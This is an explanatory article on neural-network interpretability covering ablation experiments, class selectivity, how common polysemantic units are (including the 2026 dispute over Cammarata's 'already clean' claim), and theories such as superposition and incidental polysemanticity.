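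A negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. Twenty networks were trained for each setting. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the average selectivity was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.57% when α was 0. With an α of −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. With an α of −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with an α of 0. Every positive α tested lowered accuracy, down to about 25% when α was 5. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of about 20.

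Selectivity could have shifted from single units to mixtures of units, where the selectivity index would not detect it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the mixture with the highest selectivity. They found that this maximum also fell as they discouraged selectivity more strongly, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Those layers may still have had class-selective directions that did not align with single units.

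The experiment shows that a network can do well with much less class selectivity in its units, but an ordinary network may still rely on the selective units it has. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) therefore goes too far in concluding from these results that class selectivity in single units may be "a red herring" for understanding networks. Class selectivity is also different from association with a concept. For example, a unit that responds to snow may help to recognize several kinds of scene, which gives it a low class selectivity even if it matches "snow" perfectly. Morcos and colleagues said that their results might not extend to units selective for features other than classes.

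### Removing ski slopes and adding doors

Bau and colleagues tested units that match such concepts. In their VGG-16 scene classifier, they set units in the last convolutional layer to zero without retraining the network. For each class, they measured how accurately the network could tell it from all the others in a balanced test. They ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced this accuracy on training images, then measured accuracy on new images.

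The four units most important for recognizing ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table shows the effect of removing 20 units.

| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
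| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

With the formulas above, the 20 units have a necessity of only 0.34 and a sufficiency of 0.95. Both are calculated from accuracies that include the 50% expected from guessing. If only accuracy above 50% counts, they become 0.89 and 0.88, so the 20 units come close to being both necessary and sufficient for this class. The pattern held across all 365 classes. Removing a class's top 20 units reduced average accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead reduced it by only 3.6 points.

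Removing only a few units was enough to cause harm, and the units important to many classes tended to match concepts best. These findings are more informative than the harm itself, which was expected because Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much damage their removal did. The finding about units important to many classes fits the snow example and suggests that class selectivity was the wrong property for judging whether interpretable units matter.

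Bau and colleagues got more direct evidence about association from a network that generates images of churches and their surroundings, because they chose which units to test by their IoU with a concept rather than by their effect. When they zeroed the 20 units that best matched trees, 53.3% of the tree pixels disappeared across 10,000 images. Buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them. These units help to draw trees, but other units must contribute too, because nearly half of the tree pixels remained.

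Bau and colleagues also switched on the 20 units that best matched doors, by forcing them to a high activation at a chosen position. A door usually appeared if the position was on a building, especially where there was already a window. The door's size and style suited the building. Adding a door in the sky or on a tree was nearly impossible, so the units are sufficient to produce a door only in a suitable context. In the kitchen generator, unit 314 was usually more active in images with large windows, but it was not necessary for them, because the generator could draw large windows without activating it.

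### When an ablation misleads

If ablating a unit has no effect, the network may not use it, or another unit may substitute for it. For example, when a and b are both 1, removing b alone leaves the output at 2 both in y = 2a + 0b, which doesn't use b, and in y = 2 max(a, b), where a substitutes for b. Removing a first and then b distinguishes the two cases. If the network doesn't use b, removing it after a changes nothing further, whereas if b is a substitute for a, the output stays at 2 without a and drops to 0 once b is removed too.

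*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that removing some pairs of units did more damage than the two single removals combined, which is evidence that some units can substitute for each other.

Training can also add redundancy. Dropout switches off random units during training, so the network can't depend on any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to half the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing a single unit afterwards harmed recognition of any class much less, and far fewer units matched a concept. Barez and colleagues report that in language models, the group of components researchers identify for a behaviour typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in that behaviour, and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

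The opposite mistake is to find an effect that says little about how the network normally works. Suppose a and b are equal for every real photograph, and the network computes

y = 2a − 5|a − b|

The second term is then always zero, and the score for a dog is 2. Setting b to zero makes the score 2 − 5 = −3, so b looks very important. But no photograph produces this state, because an activation of 0 is normal for b only when a is not 1. Mean ablation and resampling b alone also separate a from b. Replacing both activations with those from a photograph without a dog avoids the problem, but only if the researcher knows that a and b belong together.

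### Interventions in language models

The 2025 study that zeroed universal units in GPT-2 did not link their effect to particular concepts. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) linked the effect of changing features, rather than single units, to the concept "plural". The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations using a few features from a large set.

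They used pairs of prompts such as "The man that the dog sees" and "The men that the dog sees", where the next verb should agree with the man or the men. For each prompt, they calculated a score B for how strongly the model preferred singular verbs to plural ones, using 367 verbs. They then gave a feature in the plural prompt the value it had in the singular prompt, and calculated

strength = (B after the change − B for the plural prompt) / (B for the singular prompt − B for the plural prompt)

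A strength of 1 means that the model treats the plural subject as fully singular. The formula for changing singular to plural is similar. The table gives the results for the feature with the largest effect in each model, taken from the list of numbers that represents a word before the first layer.

| Model | Plural made singular | Singular made plural |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.56 | 0.26 |
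| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.46 | 0.69 |

In Pythia and Gemma, removing a plural feature had a much larger effect than adding one. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark plural nouns and treat singular as the default. In Pythia, eight features had an effect on these prompts, and their strengths for changing plural to singular add up to 3.6. These strengths can't be separate shares of the difference, because such shares would add up to at most 1. Perhaps the model needs several of the features together, like a and b in min(a, b), which would also explain why adding only one does little.

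Solinsky and Pakhomov also found features that were associated with plural nouns but did not affect the verb. Gradients were an unreliable shortcut for finding the features that did affect it. On one set of sentences, a gradient search found only one of three features that had a strong effect when the researchers changed them.

Another feature strongly promoted plural verbs when Solinsky and Pakhomov switched it on at the end of a prompt. But in sentences like "The men that the dog sees", its ordinary activations depended on whether "dog" was singular or plural, not on whether "men" was. The model therefore could not have been using it to make the verb agree with "men". After this, Solinsky and Pakhomov also required a feature's normal activations to differ clearly between singular and plural subjects before they accepted that the model used it for agreement.

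## What counts as a polysemantic unit, and how common they are

The unit that was relevant to both watermarks and a puma's whiskers seems to have more than one meaning. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. But people can reasonably disagree about what counts as one concept. A unit that responds to cats and dogs has two meanings if each species is a concept, but only one if mammals are a single concept. Estimates of how many units are polysemantic therefore vary widely, and they were publicly disputed in October 2026.

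### When "dog or car" is one concept

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 images show dogs, another 50 show cars, and a unit is active on 40 of the dogs, 40 of the cars and nothing else. Its overlap with each description is

dog: 40/(40 + 40 + 10) = 0.44

dog or car: 80/(80 + 20) = 0.80

The unit matches "dog or car" exactly as well as a unit active only on 40 dogs would match "dog". The score doesn't show whether "dog or car" is one concept or two. If the 50 cars were cats, every number would stay the same, but "dog or cat" sounds much more like a single concept, perhaps because English has the word "pet".

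Part of this problem has an empirical answer. Suppose the unit is active on 40 of 50 dogs and 40 of 50 cats, and the collection also has 50 images of horses. If the unit is inactive on all the horses, its overlap is 80/100, or 0.80, with "dog or cat" and 80/150, or 0.53, with "mammal", so "dog or cat" describes it better. If it is active on 40 of the horses, "mammal" rises to 120/150, or 0.80, and "dog or cat" falls to 80/140, or 0.57. A researcher choosing between a narrow description and a broad one therefore needs examples that fit only the broad one.

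The same approach can reveal a concept that nobody has labelled. In the dog and car example, 20 of the images left the unit inactive. Perhaps those 20 showed dogs with round faces and cars seen from the side, while all 80 images that activated the unit had a V-shaped outline. If only five other images in the collection have such an outline, the overlap with "V shape" is 80/85, or 0.94. "V shape" then fits better than "dog or car" and is a simpler description. Mu and Andreas's unit for vertical rails was a similar case.

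A description can also cover all the examples without explaining anything. "Object" covers both dogs and cars, but if all 1,000 images show an object, its overlap is only 0.08. More contrived descriptions are harder to dismiss, because with enough ingenuity one can find a property that fits any finite set of images. The best protection is to write down the description before testing it on new images.

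One can also look at what the network does with the unit, instead of what the examples have in common. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) do this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, partly because they think the label "polysemantic" can depend on what one counts as a single concept. They trace which earlier units drive a unit's activation and which later units use it, and group the resulting paths into "modes". For example, a unit would have two modes if fur and snout units activated it for dogs, wheel and windscreen units activated it for cars, and later units used it differently in the two cases. It would have one mode if the same edge detectors activated it for both and the same later units used it in the same way. The problem of granularity remains, because someone still has to decide how similar two paths must be to belong to the same mode, but that decision is about the network's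 calculations rather than English nouns.

Whether a unit counts as polysemantic can depend on whether we judge it by its inputs or its output. A feed-forward unit has fixed outgoing weights w, so whenever its activation is a, it adds a × w to the running list for that token. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show a unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it asks about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this unit is active doesn't mention the name. The unit appears polysemantic if judged by its inputs, which concern the unrelated subjects of hacking and scripture, but not if judged by its output, which promotes the same name in both cases.

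### Unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1

The best-known polysemantic unit is number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, a 2014 image network also known as GoogLeNet. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others presented it as a unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The two seemed to have nothing in common, so the unit became a standard example of a network combining concepts arbitrarily.

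Cammarata withdrew that interpretation on 15 October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of networks, and he helped write the 2023 study that used GPT-4 to describe units. He looked again at images he had seen hundreds of times, asked what one thing they might all show, and concluded that it was a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he told *MIT Technology Review* that this took him about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the network.

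The unit's responses to several other objects support the new interpretation. It is active for the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes. Round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the unit doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

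The pool table, the train and the flames are the most informative of these, because "cat or car" would not have predicted them. The dobermann and the snail are less useful. They count against a broad description such as "animal", but both "cat or car" and "V shape" predict that the unit will not respond to them. Cats with round faces and cars seen from the side would be a better test, since the two descriptions give different predictions for them. An even better test would be to edit only the outline of the head in a photograph of a cat and see whether the activation falls.

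A few examples also can't show how closely the unit follows V shapes. If it responded to most cats and cars but to only one in twenty of the other V shapes in a large collection, "cat or car" would still be the better description, and the pool table would be a real but minor exception.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics, he clarified that the unit still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. This is weaker than his first statement, which the newsletter thezvi quotes as "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron". The first statement suggests that a bare V on a plain background should activate the unit about as strongly as a cat does. Under the revised one, the unit could respond weakly to a bare V and strongly to a V that is part of a cat or a car. In that case, describing it only as a V detector would leave out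 something the network had learned about cats and cars.

The rereading is more convincing because other units fit the same pattern. Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred units that respond to a particular pose, whether the object is a car, a dog or something else. When a unit puzzles him, he asks how he would describe it without using groups of nouns. The same question is useful to anyone working with a labelled dataset such as Broden. Broden has no category for poses, so a pose unit will probably get a label like "car" or a list of objects joined by OR.

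He gives a similar example from a large language model. One unit responded mostly to "pr", but also to URLs containing strings in Base64, an encoding that turns any data into letters, digits and a few symbols. He decoded the strings and found words with "pr". The connection makes sense because words that start with the same letters usually start with the same characters in Base64. For example, "price" becomes "cHJpY2U=" and "print" becomes "cHJpbnQ=".

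Cammarata concludes from cases like these that a unit is often called polysemantic only because the observer has not yet found a good explanation for it. This is clearly true of some units. But if every failure to find a common concept can be blamed on the observer, no unit could count as evidence against this claim. Testing it requires sampling units at random and counting how many have a common concept, by a standard that some of them could fail.

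### Counting units with one main job

Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata used current AI tools to study a random sample of 500 units from GPT-2 XL, the language model from the 2023 study. He estimates that about 70% of them have one main meaning. In his essay, he estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a newer model, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have "one main job, often with small related offshoots", about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are "not yet understood". He calls the Qwen audits preliminary and says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

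The table compares these counts with others from language models, along with Mu and Andreas's inspection of an image network.

| Source | Network | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and Andreas, 2020 | ResNet-18 | Units that respond to at least some unrelated concepts | 31% of 128 |
| The 2023 study with GPT-4 | GPT-2 XL | Units that pass its most generous test of interpretability | 1.7% |
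| Cammarata | GPT-2 XL | Units with one main meaning | about 70% of 500 |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job | about 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Units with only one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest | a majority |
| Shone and Dunlap | Language models | Sampled cases in which a unit adds two unrelated concepts at once | about 1% or fewer |

Each row measures something slightly different. The 1% in the last row, for example, is a share of cases, not the share of units that are polysemantic. A unit that adds "John" for two unrelated reasons wouldn't count as adding two concepts.

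The term "pole" needs some explanation. A ReLU unit can't have a negative activation, but many recent language models use a design called SwiGLU, in which each unit calculates two sums from its inputs and multiplies them. If g is the first sum, called the gate, and u is the second,

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e^(−g))

When g is 3, SiLU(g) is 2.86, so the activation is 5.7 if u is 2 and −5.7 if u is −2. When g is −3, the activation is only −0.28 or 0.28. So the unit is nearly off when the gate is well below zero, and its activation can be strongly positive or negative when the gate is open. The two ends of this range are the unit's poles. A positive activation adds a multiple of w to the running list and a negative one subtracts it, so the poles have opposite effects on the rest of the network, and quite different inputs may produce them. The "John" unit is active at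 its negative pole, since its gate is open only when its activation is negative.

Counting poles gives a higher pass rate than counting whole units would. If 10% of all poles fail the test, the failures could be concentrated in 10% of units or spread over 20% of them, so between 80% and 90% of units would have one main job at each pole. Many of these units could still have two jobs in total, one at each pole, which the audit doesn't count as polysemantic. This is defensible because the sign of the activation always distinguishes the two jobs for the rest of the network, but it would misstate the result to say that 90% of units have one meaning. The distinction hardly matters in GPT-2 XL, because its activation function never goes below about −0.17, which leaves each unit with one useful pole.

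As thezvi points out, the table's figures of 1.7% and 90%, from three years apart, are not directly comparable, so the rise does not show how much progress was made. A unit counted toward the 1.7% in 2023 only if GPT-4 could predict its activations token by token from a description of it. The 2026 audits checked only whether a unit or pole has one main job. A unit whose strong activations all concern the *Titanic* could pass the 2026 test but fail the 2023 one if GPT-4 described it badly or could not predict which words in a passage about the ship would activate it most.

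Better tools and an easier question must together account for the whole difference between 1.7% and 70%. Both figures are for GPT-2 XL, so a change of model can't explain it, and sampling error for 500 units is only about 4 percentage points in either direction. Scoring the new descriptions with the 2023 method and counting how many units pass would show how much the tools and the question each contributed.

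*Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study from Anthropic, used yet another standard. Cammarata recalls that the median unit in its one-layer model scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. This standard comes closer to asking whether a person can make sense of a unit at all. But the model was far smaller, so the result doesn't show how such ratings have changed for a given network.

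### How far down to count

The number of meanings a unit has also depends on how weak an activation one counts. In one of Cammarata's examples, a unit for the *Titanic* responds more weakly to stories about other voyages, and to steam engines and other technology of the period. In another, a unit for Donald Trump responds more weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Each unit has one specific meaning under a strict threshold, but a broader theme or several related meanings under a looser one, depending on who is counting.

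Even how researchers set the threshold makes a large difference. Suppose a unit's highest activation on a million tokens is 10, and it exceeds 5 on only 100 of them. A researcher who keeps everything above half the maximum looks at those 100 tokens, while one who keeps the top 1% looks at 10,000, of which 99% have activations of 5 or less. Cammarata is inclined to oppose standardising the threshold across units, because he thinks each unit's natural range should be trusted. This may suit the study of a single unit, but it makes an overall percentage of polysemantic units harder to reproduce, because each auditor has to decide where every unit's meaningful activations begin.

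The tools can also make units look more polysemantic than they are. When Cammarata looked into the apparently unrelated jobs of the *Titanic* unit, he found that it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. His tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text as context. In the sets of units he has examined more closely, he estimates that closer to 97% are not arbitrary mixtures, considering only strong activations, though he adds that these samples are relatively small.

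Tigges and colleagues tested how much weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its units for each token. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of these units' activations in each pass through the network, the loss rose by 2.9%. If the original loss was 2 nats per token, that would raise perplexity by about 6%. Most of the units' effect on the output therefore comes from a small share of their activations, which supports judging a unit mainly by its strong ones. But the 2.9% is an average, and the effect could be much larger on a few kinds of text. Ignoring weak activations is therefore safer when describing what a unit usually does than when ruling something out.

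### Is "one main job" too loose a standard?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks its definition of a unit with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

Much in the essay supports that complaint. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata recommends treating a unit that means two or three things as "one neuron with a few grouped meanings", arguing that the network treats the meanings as similar. The "dog or car" unit could also pass under this rule. The argument is reasonable if there is separate evidence of similarity, for example that the same earlier units activate it in both cases. Sharing a unit can't count as that evidence, because then every unit would pass.

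People also find themes easily, and the annotators who looked at BERT saw patterns for random directions about as often as for units. If an audit finds that 90% of poles have one main job, the result is therefore hard to interpret without the same figure for random directions. Another useful control would be to mix the strongest examples of two unrelated units, present them as one unit, and count how often the auditor finds one main job.

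Cammarata replies in part by playing down the 90% figure. He says that it depends on what counts as "one thing", such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one, and that little in the field depends on this choice. He gave a figure because early reviewers felt lost without one. He thinks it matters much more why things share a unit, and that most of what still looks polysemantic comes from recursive generalization, in which a unit's original meaning branches out into related ones, rather than from superposition. If he is right about the cause, the exact percentage matters less. But the press repeated the 90% figure, and it can't settle whether networks are "clean" because it changes with the auditor's idea of "one thing".

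In the technical companion to the essay, Tigges and colleagues use a more demanding test by checking whether a description predicts what a unit will do. AI agents experimented on units and wrote descriptions, which a separate model then used to judge whether a unit would be active in a given passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy, since a model given only the description "ships" for the *Titanic* unit would also do very well, because random text rarely mentions ships. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a description is narrow enough.

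Simulating the activations token by token is harder. Tigges and colleagues ablated a unit and then replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The agents also wrote text that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the agents had found something the units respond to, but not that they had found everything, because either meaning of a unit with two meanings can activate it very strongly.

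Their conclusion is more guarded than the essay's title. They say that some units are "genuinely polysemantic", but that when a unit has several modes that matter, there are only a few and their methods can identify them. One of their examples is a unit for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. The study doesn't directly check the 90% estimate, because it used a different model, and it isn't independent of that estimate, because Cammarata is one of its authors. The result from Shone and Dunlap, who worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme, is more independent. It suggests that even if many units respond to unrelated inputs, they rarely push the output towards two unrelated concepts at once.

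Nanda has another objection, which would apply even if every unit had one clear main function. Hindustan Times reports that he worries that understanding part of what a unit does will not guarantee a complete understanding. In his deliberately absurd example, a unit for pointed objects combines with a unit for socks to form part of a plan to take over the world. The same problem arises with units E and F in the distributed code for four animals. E could be described as "canine" and F as "pet", so both are monosemantic, yet neither description mentions dogs, which the code represents by having both units on. A network with 100,000 units has about 5 billion pairs, too many to check by hand.

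Small gaps in understanding also add up when many units contribute to one output. If 97% of units are understood and an output depends on 20 of them, the chance that all 20 are understood is 0.97²⁰, or 54%, assuming that the gaps fall at random. With 200 units it is 0.2%. Cammarata is more optimistic. He expects that the last few units should be easier to explain than the first, as in a crossword, where every answer constrains the ones still missing. This is plausible for units that work closely with ones researchers already understand, but less so for rare behaviour, because a unit's unusual role may not appear in any of the examples used to explain the others.

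Head Topics reports a related objection, that a full understanding requires explaining how units connect to form circuits. Neither side really disputes this. Cammarata proposes studying units and their circuits together, and Tigges and colleagues define their modes by the circuits a unit takes part in. Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many units before a model gets a fact wrong, though the units involved generally represent concepts related to that fact. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to understand how a model recalls a fact, but it also means the explanation will list many units and what each adds.

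## Why a unit responds to several things

Some units respond to things that are hard to cover with a single description. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite examples that Dreyer and others found in 2024 near the end of a ResNet50. One unit responded to lipstick and wild boars, another to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Clock faces and combination locks both have a round dial, but that doesn't explain the response to the birds.

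The usual explanation for a unit that responds to several things is superposition, in which a network has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so some features have to share units. But two features could also land on the same unit by chance at the start of training, or a unit could start with one meaning and extend to related ones. If units hold arbitrary mixtures of features, researchers have to untangle them before studying the network, but they can study a unit as it is if its meanings grew out of one.

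### Why a concept might have its own unit

A single unit is a sensible place to look for a concept only if its axis differs from other directions in the layer's space. In a purely linear network, no axis is special. Suppose one layer computes h = Wx and the next computes y = Vh. For any rotation Q,

y = Vh = (VQᵀ)(Qh)

If two consecutive linear layers have weights W and V, replacing these with QW and VQᵀ, where Q is a rotation, rotates the activations between the layers but leaves the outputs unchanged. Both versions have the same error, so training to reduce the error does not favor either one. Solinsky and Pakhomov give an example in which "noun", "singular" and "animal" have the codes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If these are replaced with (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1), the next layer can be adjusted to keep the outputs the same, but each number then depends on all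 three concepts.

An activation function such as ReLU restricts this freedom. Suppose a photograph of a dog gives two units the sums (1, 0), a photograph of a car gives (0, 1), and a photograph of both gives (1, 1). ReLU leaves all three pairs unchanged. The table shows the effect of rotating the sums by 45 degrees before applying ReLU.

| Photograph | Rotated sums | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
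| Car | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) |
| Dog and car | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |

A dog with a car now looks the same as a car at twice the strength, so later layers can't recover the dog. Keeping each concept on its own unit avoids this loss, which can push training towards the units' axes. But the network doesn't have to use them. If each unit added a constant large enough to keep its sums positive, ReLU would change nothing and the rotated code would work too.

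Solinsky and Pakhomov attribute polysemanticity to the freedom to change coordinates, though they accept that activation functions somewhat concentrate meaning in single units. Their explanation fits a transformer's running list of numbers better than its feed-forward units. It also means a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. In the rotated code, both units respond to dogs and cars, even though the two concepts have two dimensions to themselves and their directions are at right angles.

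The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* draws the same distinction in its title. A reader commented that a direction may carry a single concept that the researcher doesn't know. For instance, someone who has barely studied thermodynamics might not recognize a direction that tracks entropy.

### More features than dimensions

Elhage and others developed the theory of superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which asks why units match features cleanly in some networks but rarely do in language models. They trained a small network to squeeze n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then recover them:

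h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the strengths of the features, and each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Training minimizes the squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each feature is absent with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1.

The smallest case, with two equally important features and one dimension, shows why sparsity matters. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is present. The network can store the first feature alone, h = x₁, and always output the average for the second, which gives an expected error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can store both features in opposite directions, h = x₁ − x₂, and recover them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The recovery is exact unless both features are present, when each output is too low by the smaller of the two strengths.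 The expected error is then p²/3.

| Probability that a feature is present | Error, one feature stored | Error, both stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Storing two features in one dimension is better than storing only one of them only when p is below 4/7, because collisions are then rare enough to add less error than leaving out the second feature would. The trained toy networks also store more features as sparsity rises. With five features in two dimensions and no sparsity, the network stores the two most important at right angles and drops the rest. At 80% sparsity it stores four, as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stores all five.

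ReLU is essential here. Without it, a strength of 1 for the first feature would make the second output −1, so the features would interfere even when only one was present. If the features are independent, a linear version stores only the m most important ones, however sparse they are.

Large networks have much more room for this than the toy model does. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√m, which is 0.03 for 1,000 dimensions. If 100 other features are present, their interference adds up to about 0.03 × √100, or 0.3. So a layer of that size can hold many more than 1,000 features if only a small number are present at once.

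### Five features in a pentagon

When the toy network stores five features in two dimensions, their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose each has a length of 1. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144 degrees apart and have a cosine of −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 1, Wᵀh is

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

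A bias b of −0.31 brings the two neighbours to zero, and ReLU removes the negative values. Only feature 1 is left, at 0.69 of its true strength. Making every direction 20% longer and adjusting the bias to match would restore the output to about 1, but features weaker than 0.31 would still disappear.

| Features present | Wᵀh | Output after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
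| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The last row shows the same kind of mistake as reading a wolf and a cat as a dog. The network outputs feature 2, which is absent, and misses both features that are present. Such mistakes are uncommon if each feature is present 10% of the time, because 59% of inputs then have no features, 33% have one and only 8% have two or more.

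The two coordinates of h don't correspond to particular features. If the features are independent and vary equally, the correlation between the first coordinate and a feature at angle θ is cos θ/√2.5. For the second coordinate, it is sin θ/√2.5. With feature 1 at 10 degrees from the first axis, the correlations are:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
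| First coordinate | 0.62 | 0.09 | −0.57 | −0.44 | 0.30 |
| Second coordinate | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.28 | −0.45 | −0.56 |

Both coordinates correlate with all five features, so no label for either would be right. The angle of 10 degrees is arbitrary because the hidden layer is linear and its axes aren't special. These coordinates therefore resemble the running list in a transformer more than its feed-forward units. Elhage and others also tried a hidden layer with ReLU. Each of its units represented one feature when features were common, and more units became polysemantic as features became rarer.

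### Sharing a unit by chance

Superposition explains sharing by a shortage of units. Lecomte and others (2023) showed that features can also share a unit when there are enough units for each feature to have its own, and called this incidental polysemanticity. They used a network much like the toy above, but with at least as many hidden units as features, only one feature present at a time, and a penalty on the absolute values of the weights.

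Each feature starts with a small random weight on every unit. Reducing the error makes these weights grow in proportion to their size, while the penalty subtracts the same amount from each. The smaller weights therefore shrink to zero and only the largest remains, so a feature tends to end up on the unit where its starting weight was largest.

When training starts, two features can have their largest weights on the same unit. If the weights have the same sign, each feature produces a false output for the other, and training separates them. If the signs are opposite, as in h = x₁ − x₂, one feature makes the unit's activation positive and the other makes it negative. The ReLU at the output then removes the interference, so training doesn't separate them. Lecomte and others found that noise in the hidden layer can also cause features to share a unit.

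A rough count shows how common this would be. With m units, two features start strongest on the same one with a probability of 1/m, and half of those pairs have opposite signs. For n features, the expected number of lasting pairs is

n(n − 1)/(4m)

With 100 features and 1,000 units, the formula gives about 2.5 pairs of features that share a unit, even though at least 900 units have no feature. With 10,000 units, it gives about 0.25 pairs. The formula only illustrates the mechanism, because real networks have many features present at once and use different activation functions. The two features in each pair occupy opposite poles of their unit, so an audit that counts poles would miss these pairs.

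### Growing from one meaning to another

Cammarata thinks a unit can come to respond to several things through what he calls recursive generalization, in which it grows offshoots during training, as a branch grows smaller branches. One unit first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He doesn't think a shortage of room or bad luck explains most of what looks like polysemanticity. He traces the idea of recursive generalization to a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper he worked on, though at the time he had not watched units grow over training.

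The rule by which networks learn suggests how this could happen. For a ReLU unit with activation a and incoming activations x, one training step changes the incoming weights by

Δw = −η (∂L/∂a) x if the unit is active, and 0 if it is not

where L is the error and η a small constant. A unit that is off for an input learns nothing from it. The "iy" unit is already active at "diy", so if more activation there helps to predict words like "shelves" or "paint", its response to "diy" will grow. "Do it yourself" calls for similar predictions. If earlier layers represent it much like "diy", the unit will be slightly active there too, and that response can also grow.

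The links in such a chain can be of different kinds. Spelling connects "iy" to "diy", and meaning connects "diy" to "do it yourself". If the unit still responds to "iy" when it appears in other words, someone who examines only the trained network may find that the unit responds to "Riyadh" and "do it yourself" and conclude that the two are unrelated.

But the learning rule alone doesn't ensure that the things a unit responds to are related. With random starting weights, a ReLU unit is active for about half of all inputs, so early training could lead it to respond to almost anything. New responses are likely to be related to existing ones only once earlier layers place related inputs close together. Recursive generalization could therefore describe later training well even if what many units respond to at the start is random.

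In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata lists other causes of puzzling units: bad tools, bad explanations made with those tools, bad learning because of the architecture or training data, and superposition. He still argues that networks use one learning principle "if not everywhere, then nearly enough" for researchers to study them directly.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict about a unit's meanings, about networks with more units per layer, and about training.

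| | Superposition | Incidental polysemanticity | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit's meanings | Can be unrelated, but are rarely present together | Paired at random | Linked, sometimes through a meaning in between |
| Wider networks | Less sharing, if the number of useful features stays the same | Less sharing, but some even with units to spare | Narrower meanings |
| Training history | No need for a meaning in between | Sharing starts with the random weights | New meanings grow out of earlier ones |

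If a unit responds to both "diy" and "do it yourself", their related meanings don't prove that it represents a single concept. Superposition works best for features that don't occur together, and a token that ends "diy" can't also end "do it yourself". The two could therefore share a unit with little interference, even if their similar meanings played no part.

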